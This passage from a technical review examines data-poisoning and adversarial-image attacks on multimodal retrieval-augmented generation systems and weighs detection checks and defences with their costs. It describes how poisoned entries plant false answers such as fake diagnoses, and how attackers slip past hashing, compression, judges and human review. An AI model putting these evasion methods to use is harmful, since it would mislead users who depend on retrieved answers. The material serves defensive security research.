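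This attack worked better with a larger store. GeoRSCLIP returned a weather text for 19.4% of questions when the store held 10,000 texts, and for 41.1% when it held the full collection. Unlike an altered stored image, which faces more competitors as the store grows, an altered query has more weather texts to match.

Han and colleagues measured answers only for the 303 images where the attack on GeoRSCLIP had succeeded. The generators received the altered image and the top three retrieved texts. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned weather in 28% of its answers where it had not before, and Qwen2.5-VL, the most affected model, did so in 57%. If none of the answers for the other 397 images changed, the rates across all 700 are 12% and 25%.

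The three attacks differ in what they demand of the attacker and in what they achieve:

| | HV-Attack | Medusa | CloudWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The retriever itself | Similar public models | The retriever's encoders, or those of a similar retriever |
| What a person might notice | Almost nothing at 8/255 | Almost nothing at 8/255, possibly grain at 32/255 | Cloud or haze, which may look artificial |
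| Effect on the answer | Fewer correct answers | A false diagnosis chosen in advance | Mentions of weather, or details missed beneath it |

### Can the generator recover?

The generator also receives the user's image, so it can check the retrieved text against that image. Tests by Shereen and colleagues showed that noise computed for a retriever has little effect on an unrelated generator. In the archive example, the generator probably still recognises a bridge and could detect that a caption about the town hall doesn't fit.

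The results in *HV-Attack* allow a rough estimate of how much retrieving the wrong passages lowers accuracy. On OK-VQA, X-Transfer noise alone hardly affected the fine-tuned retriever, but it cut BLIP-2's correct answers from 44.6% to 38.6%, presumably by disrupting how the generator processed the photo. The full attack, which used the same noise on the generator's copy and also misdirected the retriever, cut them to 31.3%. The wrong passages therefore account for about 7 points of the drop. With LLaVA, a stronger generator, the corresponding figures were 67.3%, 61.0% and 57.8%, so the wrong passages account for only about 3 points.

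The medical results are less encouraging. Shang and colleagues write that the generator received the retrieved reports with "the original image". If they mean the scan before alteration, LLaVA-Med received unaltered scans of healthy chests and still reported pneumonia in up to 99% of them. One false draft report mentions a pacemaker and an old fracture near the shoulder. The model probably copied these from other patients' reports, since its draft for the same case before the attack mentions neither.

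With CloudWeb, the generator may be describing the altered image, which does contain a cloud that may hide what the user asked about. When asked how many buildings one image showed, Qwen2.5-VL described numerous buildings before the attack and reported none under the cloud afterward. Han and colleagues didn't test altered images with the correct texts, so it is unknown how much of the damage came through retrieval.

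Other research suggests that generators often rely more on text than on images. The survey *Ask in Any Modality* (2025) lists over-reliance on text as a common weakness of multimodal RAG. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) selected 920 questions about images that eleven models had all answered correctly, then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 51.7% on average, ranging from 16.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are no longer current and were tested without extended reasoning. The messages also argued for a specific error, whereas a caption about the wrong building contains no claim about the user's photo.

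In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) found that giving models correct documents made some previously right answers wrong. These were a small share of the total, and retrieval still improved accuracy overall. Jung and Wang suggest that a long document leaves less attention for the image, because the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input counts, add up to 1. They measured this drop in attention to the image, but it was just as large when the model answered correctly, so it can't by itself explain which answers go wrong. They also found that the models tended to copy from the end of the document.

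Even if the generator rejects the wrong text, it still doesn't have the correct one. Neither the photo nor the model's memory is likely to supply the opening date of a small town's railway bridge, so the best the generator can do is reply that it doesn't know.

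## Why are these attacks harder to detect than flipped labels?

An attack lasts only until someone notices the poisoned entry and deletes it. Flipped labels are fairly easy to notice because each one contradicts its image. In a clean-label attack, the label matches what a person sees in the image, but the features or embedding that a model computes from the image match something else. Comparing the image with its text and label will usually miss this mismatch, but checking the features or embedding may reveal it.

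### Checks on training labels

Suppose someone labels a photo of a fish "dog". Anyone who looks can see the mistake. A computer can find it too, because the most similar photos in the collection are labeled "fish" and a model trained on the other examples predicts "fish".

Nearest-neighbour agreement compares each photo's label with the labels of similar photos. A model converts every training photo into a list of features, and the check finds the *k* photos whose features are closest to those of the photo being checked. If most of them have a different label, the check flags the photo.

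Confident learning uses predictions instead. A large network can memorise a false label, so the defender trains the network on part of the data, collects its predictions for the rest, and rotates the parts until every photo has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. The defender then computes a threshold for each class *j*:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}p(j\mid x)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled *j*, and $p(j\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to class *j* for photo *x*. The threshold for a class is the model's average confidence in that class across the photos labelled with it. If the three photos labelled "fish" get probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the threshold for "fish" is 0.90. The method flags a photo labelled "dog" when the model's probability that it is a fish reaches that threshold.

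The next table shows the results of both checks, with *k* = 3 and invented numbers. The altered dog photo comes from a feature-collision attack, which gives it the features of a fish.

| Photo, labelled "dog" | Model used for the check | Labels of the three nearest photos | Probability of "fish" | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | Either model | dog, dog, dog | 0.05 | No |
| Fish with a flipped label | Either model | fish, fish, fish | 0.95 | By both checks |
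| Altered dog | An unrelated model | dog, dog, dog | 0.10 | No |
| Altered dog | The model under attack | fish, fish, fish | 0.95 | By both checks |

The flipped label fails both checks whichever model the defender uses. In this example, the altered dog photo passes when the defender uses an unrelated model, because that model doesn't respond to the pixel changes. That result isn't guaranteed, since changes computed for one network often affect others, especially similar ones. If the defender uses the model under attack, both checks catch the photo, because the attack only works if that model places the photo among the fish.

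Ordinary label checks can therefore catch some clean-label poisons if the defender runs them on the model whose features the attacker used. In the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues with dogs and fish, the defender already had those features because the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network.

Backdoors are harder to catch with confident learning. Turner and colleagues put the same trigger on 75 correctly labelled bird photos. If a defender split the data into five parts, each model would still train on about 60 of those photos. It might then learn the trigger and predict "bird" for the poisoned photos it hadn't seen, matching their labels.

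### Checks on a knowledge base

Captions don't come from a fixed list of classes, so operators can't simply take the most common caption among neighbouring entries as the correct one. The table applies four other common checks to the earlier example, in which a visitor asks about a photo of the White House and the attacker wants the answer "Buckingham Palace".

| Check | What it inspects | Dirty-label entry | Matched-pair entry | Text-unchanged entry |
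|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | The picture beside its caption | The White House with the wrong name | No mismatch, perhaps faint noise | No mismatch, perhaps faint noise |
| Caption-image agreement | The similarity of the two embeddings | Usually a low score | Depends on the embedding model | Depends on the embedding model |
| Fact-checking | The claims in the text | Nothing false in "Buckingham Palace, London" | Nothing false | Nothing false |
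| Duplicate removal | Whether two files are identical | Copies, if the attacker reuses a picture | No copies | No copies |

Even the dirty-label entry passes a text-only fact-check, because its caption accurately describes a real building and is wrong only for the photo it accompanies. Checking caption-image agreement should catch this entry, since the caption names the wrong subject. That check is less reliable when only one detail is wrong, which is how the false captions of MM-MEPA passed it.

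The wording of a matched pair can reveal the attack. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu and colleagues place the target question, word for word, at the start of all five malicious texts. A product description that opens with "Which building is shown in the attached photo?" is odd, and five with the same opening are more suspicious. A text-unchanged entry lacks this clue because an honest contributor wrote its caption.

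Fact-checking works best against attacks that state a falsehood. Liang and colleagues ran text checks on their visibly edited pictures, such as the pub with repainted downspouts. GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each picture, a second model screened the caption for attempts to manipulate the system, and a third checked its claims against the web. These checks blocked 41 of the 180 pictures (22.78%). On the same questions, the same checks blocked every entry made with PoisonedEye, which relies on injected instructions, and many made with PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG, which state the false answer in words.

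The 22.78% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for captions of unedited photos, since a strict checker would block some of those too. The attacks can still be compared with each other because they were all tested against the same checker. Unless the noise also caused errors in the caption, an image altered within a pixel budget should pass the checker at least as easily as the edited pub image, because its caption would be true in every detail.

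Liang and colleagues also tried TruFor, software that checks images for signs of forgery. It flags pictures that score 0.5 or higher, but the edited pictures averaged 0.11 and only 7 of the 180 were blocked. Edemacu and Shokri chose to alter text partly because they expected forensic software to detect heavily altered images. The TruFor result weakens that argument for local edits made with a modern image editor, but it provides little evidence about faint noise spread over a whole picture.

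### The duplicate-removal test

Duplicate removal looks for attackers who repeat themselves. The defender computes a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that comes out the same for identical files and almost certainly different for any others. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes the version for text databases, which deletes entries with matching hashes. Liu and colleagues applied it to images, using a standard hash called SHA-256:

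| Attack and dataset | Retrieval success before | Retrieval success after | Answer success before | Answer success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, InfoSeek | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Clean-label, OVEN | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Dirty-label, InfoSeek | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Dirty-label, OVEN | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Much of this difference comes from how Liu and colleagues built the dirty-label attack, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that clean-label entries are harder to detect. They used the visitor's own photo as the image in all five malicious entries for a question. Because the five files were identical, the check deleted all but one. Each clean-label entry had a separately generated and altered picture, so the check deleted none of them.

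The figure of 0.33 also overstates the defender's success. The retriever returns three entries, so one malicious entry among them gives 0.33. The surviving copy must therefore have reached the generator for nearly every question, and the generator still gave the false answer for 54% of questions on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN.

The test shows that identical copies are easy to find, regardless of their captions. An attacker could avoid detection by changing one pixel in each copy, which would give every file a different hash while leaving the false captions in place. Also matching near-identical images would catch these copies, but in a shop or news archive it would flag many innocent ones too.

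Hashes are more useful against an attacker who replaces the photo in an existing entry, which is the most likely route for a text-unchanged attack. An operator who stored the old file's hash will know that the file has changed. Most replacements are innocent, but an operator who also kept the old photo can subtract one from the other. A new photo of the same product would leave a jumble of edges and shadows, while an attack within a budget of 8/255 would leave only faint noise. A text-unchanged attack made this way may therefore be easier to spot than a newly uploaded matched pair, which has no earlier version to compare against.

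### Can people see the changes?

An altered image passes human review only if the reviewer sees nothing odd in it. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that people often call adversarial changes imperceptible, although in many settings they are not.

Papers on retrieval also mostly assert that people will miss the changes, without testing it. Liu and colleagues write that changes of 32/255 are still difficult for human reviewers to detect, and point to sample pictures. Zhang and colleagues, who made adversarial hubs, say they set their limit of 16/255 partly to reduce detection by manual inspection. The CloudWeb study did include a test with people, and most participants judged its cloud artificial.

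Researchers outside retrieval have directly measured how visible image alterations are to people. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged 50 bird photos. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed people 25 pictures altered with the M-Attack-V2 attack, mixed with 25 unaltered ones. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), eleven people voted on each face photo.

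| Pictures | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 4/255 | People recognised a majority of the altered photos |
| Birds | 8/255 | People recognised over 80% of the altered photos |
| M-Attack-V2 | 8/255 | People recognised 27.4% of the altered pictures |
| M-Attack-V2 | 16/255 | People recognised 42% of the altered pictures |
| Faces, one attack | 10/255 | The vote was right for 47% of photos, altered or not |
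| Faces, same attack | 16/255 | The vote was right for 64% of photos, altered or not |

At 8/255, one study found that people recognise most altered pictures, while another found that they miss nearly three-quarters. The set-ups partly explain the difference. People in the bird study first saw labelled examples. They then saw the same photo five times, once unaltered and once at each of four strengths, so they could compare the altered versions with the clean one. A moderator who looks at one upload, with no reason to expect noise, has neither advantage.

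How visible the noise is depends on the attack as well as the budget. In a second test of M-Attack-V2, ten people saw 40 pictures made with four different attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of those made with AnyAttack but only 32% of those made with M-Attack-V2. These percentages are relative rankings rather than detection rates, because all 40 pictures were altered and each person had to pick half of them. The gap still shows that noise within the same budget can be easier or harder to see depending on its pattern. AnyAttack was the easiest to spot even though another of the four attacks changed the pixels more on average.

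*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposes a better measure of how much an image has changed than the largest pixel change. The measure is the distance between a neural network's internal values for the original image and for the altered one. In the paper's study of seven kinds of alteration, this distance matched people's judgements well. Researchers studying retrieval attacks could easily report it, but a reviewer who has only the altered image couldn't compute it.

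The claim about 32/255 is the most doubtful. People recognised 42% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures at half that budget, 16/255. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) limited attacks that add a single noise pattern to every image to 16/255, on the grounds that larger changes are perceptible. The best clean-label results in *Poisoned-MRAG* use 32/255, the setting in which a reviewer is most likely to notice something.

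Altered pictures are harder to find in a large store than in a test because reviewers would also flag many genuine pictures. In the test of M-Attack-V2 at 8/255, people also mistook 6.9% of the unaltered pictures for altered ones. Liu and colleagues hid 250 malicious entries among 481,782 genuine ones in the InfoSeek store. Reviewers checking this store with the same accuracy would flag about 69 of the malicious pictures and 33,000 genuine ones, so only about one flagged picture in 490 would be malicious.

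### What pixel changes leave behind

An altered photo of Buckingham Palace has an embedding close to those of White House photos but is still captioned "Buckingham Palace". In the attacked encoder, the embeddings of the photo and its caption should therefore be farther apart than before the alteration. An operator can detect this by checking whether the image and caption agree, using the same encoder as the retriever. With an unrelated encoder, the pair may look normal, as the altered dog did.

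Hubs are different because the attacker moves the image towards captions in general. With ImageBind, a hub was closer to captions on average than ordinary photos were to their own captions. A hub paired with its stored caption will therefore score higher than most genuine pairs, unless that caption is unusual. A check that rejects only low scores would let the pair through.

A better check would compare each image with a few dozen unrelated captions. An ordinary photo has almost no similarity to these on average, so a hub's score would stand out. A hub aimed at one topic might go undetected, because its scores would be high only if the sample included captions on that topic.

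Comparing two encoders doesn't require any guess about what the attacker is aiming for. The scores here are invented:

| Altered photo of Buckingham Palace compared with | The retriever's encoder | An unrelated encoder |
|---|---|---|
| "Buckingham Palace" | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| "The White House" | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Both encoders would rank the right name first for a genuine photo, so their disagreement here is the warning sign. The operator should compare rankings rather than scores, since different models' scores fall in different parts of the scale.

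Transfer tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding a second encoder helps only if it is really different from the first. With two of the encoders, hubs made on other models ranked first for only 0.1–0.2% of captions, so the same hub would rarely have worked on both the first encoder and a second one of that kind. But when two models shared an image encoder, hubs made on either model ranked first for about 76% of captions on the other.

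*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compares a wider set of encoders. Images altered using one version of CLIP scored 0.24–0.61 for transfer to other versions of CLIP and 0.09–0.27 to DINOv2, a different type of model. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that an operator whose retriever uses CLIP should use a model other than CLIP for the check.

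Results from *Poisoned-MRAG* are harder to interpret. Retrieval success for clean-label entries was 97% with the main retriever, and 90% and 80% with two other CLIP models. If Liu and colleagues used the same altered images for all three, one image would often fool two CLIP encoders. But they also say the best attack settings may vary with the retriever, which suggests that they altered the images separately for each one.

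An attacker who expects the system to use a second encoder can design the alteration to fool several models at once. M-Attack-V2 does this with a group of CLIP models to make a vision-language model describe a different picture. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, it succeeded on 53% of 1,000 image pairs with GPT-6 Astra and 97% with Grok 4.7, neither of which the attacker could inspect. These images were made to change a model's description rather than to rank high in a search, but the same method would make two encoders more likely to produce the same wrong result.

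A third warning sign is fragility. Adversarial noise often raises one pixel and lowers the next, so a slight blur averages much of it away, while the main content of a photo survives. An operator can embed each image twice, before and after blurring, and measure how far the embedding moves:

$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(E(x),E(B(x))\big)$$

*E* is the encoder and *B* is the blur. If a genuine photo typically moves by 0.02 and an altered one by 0.15 (invented figures), a threshold between those values separates the two.

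However, altering genuine photos can also affect their ranking. When Zhang and colleagues applied common changes such as blurring, JPEG compression, flips and shifts in perspective to an unpoisoned collection, the right photo ranked first 14.1% less often on average. A slight blur alone should do less damage, but some genuine photos would still cross the threshold.

Attackers can also prepare for this check by applying the same changes while they optimise the image. When Zhang and colleagues did so, the hub still came first for 24.6% of captions with ImageBind, far below the 85.1% of an ordinary hub with no defence. M-Attack-V2 lost less effectiveness under JPEG compression at quality 75, which lowered its success rate from 99% to 97% against GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When an image's effect survives compression that well, comparing results before and after compression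 reveals little.

None of these signs helps detect the visibly edited picture of the pub, so someone has to know the colour of the real downspouts to catch the change. Every encoder would register the same black downspouts in the edited picture, and nearly 99% of the edited pictures that Liang and colleagues measured stayed close to the originals in the image encoder's embedding space.

Clean-label attacks are harder to detect than flipped labels for anyone who checks captions against pictures by eye, checks whether the text is true, or searches for identical files. A small pixel budget also makes the changes hard for human reviewers to see, but 32/255 is probably too large for that. If a defender recomputes embeddings with both the retriever's encoder and an unrelated one, noise made for a single model usually loses much of its advantage. To regain it, the attacker has to accept a less effective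 attack or do more work.

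## Which defences reduce the attacks, and what do they cost?

An operator can defend the system when an image enters the store, when the encoder embeds it, when the retriever ranks it, or when the generator answers. Defences at each point take extra computing time or lose some correct answers, and many do both. Because most questions put to a real system have nothing to do with an attack, a defence that spoils a few in every hundred ordinary answers can do more harm than a rare attack.

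Results also depend on whether the attacker knew about the defence. If the attacker prepared the images without accounting for it, the measured protection is closer to the defence's best case.

### Cleaning the images

Purification is meant to remove the noise from an image and keep what the image shows. Liu, Yuan and colleagues tried a two-step method on *Poisoned-MRAG*. A linear transformation removes the noise, then a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, restores the image's content. They purified all 335,135 images in the OVEN store as well as the attacker's.

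Purification reduced the clean-label attack's retrieval success by 0.65, from 0.95 to about 0.30, and its answer success by 0.66, from 0.88 to about 0.22. It reduced the dirty-label attack's retrieval success by 0.27 and its answer success by only 0.04. The dirty-label images had no noise to remove, so the fall in retrieval probably means that purification itself shifts embeddings. The stored copies then matched the visitor's photo less exactly.

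The same side effect may explain the loss on ordinary questions. With no attack, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.70, or from 41 correct answers to 35 if Liu, Yuan and colleagues used the same 50 questions. Under the clean-label attack, purification raised accuracy from 0.08 to about 0.62. If a share *f* of all questions is under attack, the system does equally well with and without purification when

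$$0.82(1-f)+0.08f=0.70(1-f)+0.62f,\qquad\text{so } f\approx 0.18$$

Purification would raise overall accuracy only if attackers had targeted more than about 18% of the questions. It is worthwhile at a lower percentage where a planted answer, such as a false diagnosis, does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Purifying the images took about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs, or roughly one second of GPU time per image. Liu, Yuan and colleagues consider this impractical for large stores. At the same speed, the 30 million images in *PIXELRAG* would need about 8,200 GPU-hours. However, the operator only has to purify the existing images once, and each new image takes one more second. The accuracy loss is the more serious objection, because it continues for as long as the system runs. The test also used images that the attacker had not designed to survive purification.

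JPEG compression and blurring need far less computation. JPEG splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern. If the rounding step is 20, noise of strength 9 is rounded to 0 and removed, while noise of strength 11 is rounded up to 20. An attacker who expects compression can therefore concentrate the noise in fewer, stronger patterns.

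In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, such changes lowered normal accuracy, and a hub prepared for them still ranked first for about a quarter of captions. Those tests also included flips and shifts in perspective, so mild compression alone may lower accuracy less. Shereen and colleagues leave the effect of JPEG compression on their altered pages to future work, but it would be worth knowing because many websites already compress uploads.

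### Making the encoder less sensitive

An operator can instead leave the images alone and use adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the encoder to ignore the noise they add. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this will work well for retrieval. Most successes have been on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, while retrieval uses larger pictures and much larger models. A retriever also has to respond to small differences between images to tell them apart, and attackers exploit that sensitivity.

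*DSPrompt*, by Liu, Lai and colleagues, uses a lighter form of adversarial training. The encoder's own weights stay fixed. At each layer, the defender adds a few "soft prompts", which are lists of trainable numbers that the layer processes alongside the image or text and then discards. Layer *ℓ* of an encoder with *L* layers gets

$$m_\ell=r^{\lceil 3\ell/L\rceil-1}$$

prompts. With 12 layers and *r* = 4, for example, the first four layers get one prompt each, the middle four get 4 and the last four get 16. Liu, Lai and colleagues put most of them near the end because the later layers bring images and text into the same space, which is where the noise has its effect. The prompts add less than 1% to the model's size.

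Training alternates between an attacker and a defender:

$$\tilde d=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\,s_\theta\big(q,(I_0+\delta,\,T)\big),\qquad\text{then lower } L(\theta;\,q,\,d^{+},\,\tilde d)$$

A simulated attacker uses PGD to find the noise δ that, when added to an image $I_0$ paired with a malicious text *T*, gives the pair the highest score for the question *q*. The defender then adjusts the prompts θ to raise the score of a genuine entry $d^{+}$ above that of the poisoned one. The loss also penalises any change in the embeddings of genuine questions and entries. The attacker recomputes the noise against the updated encoder at every step, so the defender can't just memorise one set of poisoned images.

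Liu, Lai and colleagues tested the prompts on three attacks. The defender had trained against only one of these, the type used in *PoisonedEye*. For comparison, they adapted RoCLIP, a method for training robust encoders, to rerank entries by how well image and caption agree. The last column shows how well DSPrompt preserved the normal top three results.

| Attack | Attacker's answer, no defence | With RoCLIP | With DSPrompt | Normal results preserved |
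|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 81.2% | 26.0% | 6.7% | 98.8% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 62.7% | 32.3% | 4.4% | 99.2% |
| One entry against every question, WebQA | 87.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 69.5% |
| Clean-label Poisoned-MRAG, InfoSeek | 60.0% | 58.0% | 12.0% | 92.9% |

RoCLIP hardly affected the clean-label attack, and a malicious pair still reached the top three for every question. This is to be expected, because RoCLIP checks whether the image and text agree, and in a clean-label attack they do. With DSPrompt, a malicious pair ranked first for 18% of questions, down from 100%.

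These are the best results against altered images in any of the studies here. "Near-lossless" describes the two photo collections better than WebQA, where the score for normal results was below 70%. The operator must also embed the whole store again with the new prompts, although later searches need almost no extra computation. Someone who obtained the prompts could run PGD through the protected encoder, as the simulated attacker does, so keeping the prompts private would help. All three attacks also used malicious text, so the figures don't show how the prompts would affect an attack that changes only pixels.

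### Correcting the ranking for hubs

Query-bank normalisation, or QB-Norm, was originally a remedy for natural hubs. The operator collects a bank of typical questions and records which stored images appear near the top for any of them. These images form the activation set *A*. When a new question's top result belongs to *A*, the system recalculates the scores:

$$\eta_q(j)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_{b=1}^{K}e^{\beta p_{j,b}}} & \text{if the top result is in } A\\[2ex] s_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

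Here $s_j$ is the similarity of image *j* to the new question, and $p_{j,1},\dots,p_{j,K}$ are its similarities to the *K* questions in the bank that it resembles most. The constant β sets the strength of the correction. An image that resembles everything in the bank has a large denominator, so its score falls.

The following example uses invented similarities, with β = 10 and *K* = 3:

| Stored image | Similarity to the new question | Similarity to the closest bank questions | Corrected score |
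|---|---|---|---|
| Right photo | 0.31 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 2.5 |
| General hub | 0.39 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.39 | 0.3 |
| Hub for this topic | 0.45 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 10.9 |

The correction ranks the right photo above the general hub. It doesn't help against the topic hub, because the bank contains too few questions on that topic to reveal the hub.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with ImageBind on MS COCO:

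| Hub and captions | First, no defence | First, with QB-Norm | Top ten, no defence | Top ten, with QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hub, all captions | 85.1% | 0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word hub, captions on its topic | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Cluster hub, captions on its topic | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Cluster hub, other captions | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

QB-Norm restored nearly all the accuracy lost to a general hub. The right photo came first for 49.7% of captions, up from 10.9% without the defence. QB-Norm also slightly improved the unpoisoned system's accuracy, from 48.4% to 49.9%, because it demoted natural hubs too. Unlike purification, it therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test.

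QB-Norm nearly stopped cluster hubs from ranking first for unrelated captions, but barely reduced how often they ranked first for captions on their own topic. Appearing in unrelated searches might have drawn attention to a cluster hub, so the defence makes the hub stealthier. Zhang and colleagues did not design the hubs to evade the defence.

The main drawback is upkeep. The bank has to cover whatever people may ask, which Zhang and colleagues estimate could take millions or billions of queries. The operator also has to update the calculations whenever an image arrives, because a new hub isn't yet in the activation set. Updating on a schedule takes less computation but leaves each new hub unchecked until the next update. A variant that uses only part of the bank is over 100 times faster, but with it the general hub ranked first for 3.3% of captions and in the top ten for 45.2%.

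### Rewording the question or changing the search

An attacker who has prepared an entry for one exact question may fail if the system searches with different words. Liu, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways and left the visitor's photo unchanged.

| Clean-label attack | Retrieval, original question | Retrieval, reworded | Attacker's answer, original question | Attacker's answer, reworded |
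|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 97% | 79% | 94% | 74% |
| OVEN | 95% | 95% | 88% | 87% |

Rewording weakens the effect of the question that the attacker copied into the text, but it leaves the altered pixels unchanged. This may explain why it made no difference on OVEN, where retrieval evidently depended more on the images. When Liu, Yuan and colleagues left the copied question out of the malicious text, 71% of the retrieved entries on OVEN were still malicious, compared with 42% on InfoSeek.

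Rewording the question made almost no difference to the attacks on page images by Shereen and colleagues, in which the attacker has no separate text to copy the question into. The exception was ColPali in an attack on a single question, where the altered page came first in one of five runs, down from three. Rewording requires one extra model call per question and seems to offer little protection against pixel changes.

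A system can also search with only the visitor's photo or only the question, and compare it with the stored image-text pairs. Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested both methods on 20 questions from InfoSeek, along with a third that runs the two searches separately and merges the top three results from each.

| What the system searches with | Malicious share of results | Attacker's answer | Correct answers with no attack |
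|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text together | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Image only | 55% | 60% | 35% |
| Text only | 57% | 75% | 15% |
| Each separately, merged | 56% | 65% | 60% |

Text-only search drops the visitor's photo from the query but still compares the question with whole stored pairs, so altered pixels can still affect the ranking. They probably did here, because the dirty-label pairs, which also contained the copied question but had unaltered photos, made up only 30% of the results. Image-only search looks safer than the combined search partly because the attacker had tuned the images for a query with both a photo and a question. An attacker who knew that the system used only the photo would tune them for that.

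The first two changes lose too much accuracy for most purposes. With image-only search, the attacker still got the false answer 60% of the time, so at most 40% of attacked questions could have had correct answers. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 60 percentage points. Even if every attacked question was answered wrongly before the change, attackers would have to target more than 60% of all questions for the change to raise overall accuracy. The merged search loses less accuracy, but its figures are rough because they come from only 20 questions.

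Retrieving more entries lets genuine evidence reach the generator alongside the poisoned entry. Shereen and colleagues compared retrieving one page with retrieving five, using SmolVLM as the generator. They then adapted the attack by simulating the other retrieved pages while altering the image.

| Retriever, attack on one question | One page | Five pages | Five pages, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
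| CLIP | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| GME | 0.56 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| ColPali | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The universal attack on CLIP followed the same pattern, falling from 0.93 to −0.02 and then rising to 0.54. Shereen and colleagues conclude that extra pages don't guarantee safety, which is true of CLIP. But with GME, five pages stopped even the adapted attack, and the attack on ColPali had already failed with one page. Extra pages protect an operator who already uses a newer retriever, but they lengthen the generator's input.

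Retrieving more entries can weaken an attack, but an attacker can respond by injecting more. The clean-label attack in *Poisoned-MRAG* injected five image-text pairs for each question and weakened sharply once the system retrieved more than five entries. When the attack injected ten pairs, both success rates stayed near 100% at every number of retrieved entries tested.

Ordinary text systems also hinder attackers by cutting documents into chunks and reranking the results. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question survived in its best chunk. With their smallest chunks, PoisonedRAG kept 32%, well below the 70% they found a passage needed to get past the reranker. An attack designed for both steps kept 81%. The chunking result applies mainly to long texts, because most systems don't cut up stored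 photos in this way.

### Checking the answer against its evidence

A separate vision-language model can check the retrieved page and the answer. Shereen and colleagues had three models rate whether the answer addressed the question, whether the page was relevant, and whether the page supported the answer. Under the attack on one question, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B gave average ratings of 0.03 or less out of 1 on all three, so either could have blocked the answers. SmolVLM was much less reliable, and rated the irrelevant page at 0.63 for relevance.

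Shereen and colleagues defeated judges by adapting attacks to each one, and they conclude that judges don't make the system more robust. Their results are more favourable to judges than that, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B still gave ratings close to zero to an attack adapted to other models. A capable judge that the attacker can't identify would have caught these attacks.

A judge can also block answers when there is no attack, because GME and ColPali often ranked a wrong page first even then. A strict relevance judge would correctly reject many of those pages, leaving the user with no answer. That may be better than a wrong answer, but an operator should count it as a drawback of the defence.

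Another approach limits how much influence any one entry can have. Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It asks the language model for a separate answer from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. Suppose the town archive retrieves five entries about the railway bridge. If four give the date as 1887 and one gives 1932, the false entry is outvoted. If one gives 1887, one gives 1932 and three don't mention a date, the vote is tied.

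Shereen and colleagues expect voting to catch their attack easily because it adds only one image, but they warn that voting slows the system and may reduce normal accuracy. They didn't test the defence, and experiments on text give some reason to doubt that it would work so easily. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a defence of this type against attacks that plant a single document, using 100 target questions from each of three collections. One attack still succeeded on 43% of the questions in one collection, 39% in another and 20% in the third. The experiment did not measure the defence's effect on ordinary questions.

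Voting also relies on most of the retrieved entries being benign. When the clean-label attack in *Poisoned-MRAG* fully succeeds, all three retrieved pairs are malicious, so a vote among them would confirm the false answer.

IRAG, which Luo and colleagues proposed in 2026, is one of the few defences meant for stores that contain both images and text. According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, it examines the images, matches them with their text, and uses several references for each question to separate harmful entries from safe ones. They accept that such methods can work in controlled settings, but object that IRAG needs several overlapping references per question, adds work that grows with the number of queries, and may not transfer to new kinds of attack. They are promoting a rival method, but the need for overlapping references is a real limit, because a small archive may hold only one photo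 of the railway bridge and have nothing to compare it with.

### Choosing which source to trust

A system can also ignore retrieved evidence it rates as unreliable and answer from what the model learned in training. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) tests this on QIMG-7, a set of 110 questions, each with accurate and falsified versions of the evidence. The falsified evidence includes false captions, pictures of the wrong subject, false text written into the image, and visible patches. It does not include images altered with faint noise held to a pixel budget, and the test starts after retrieval, so it does not measure effects on ranking.

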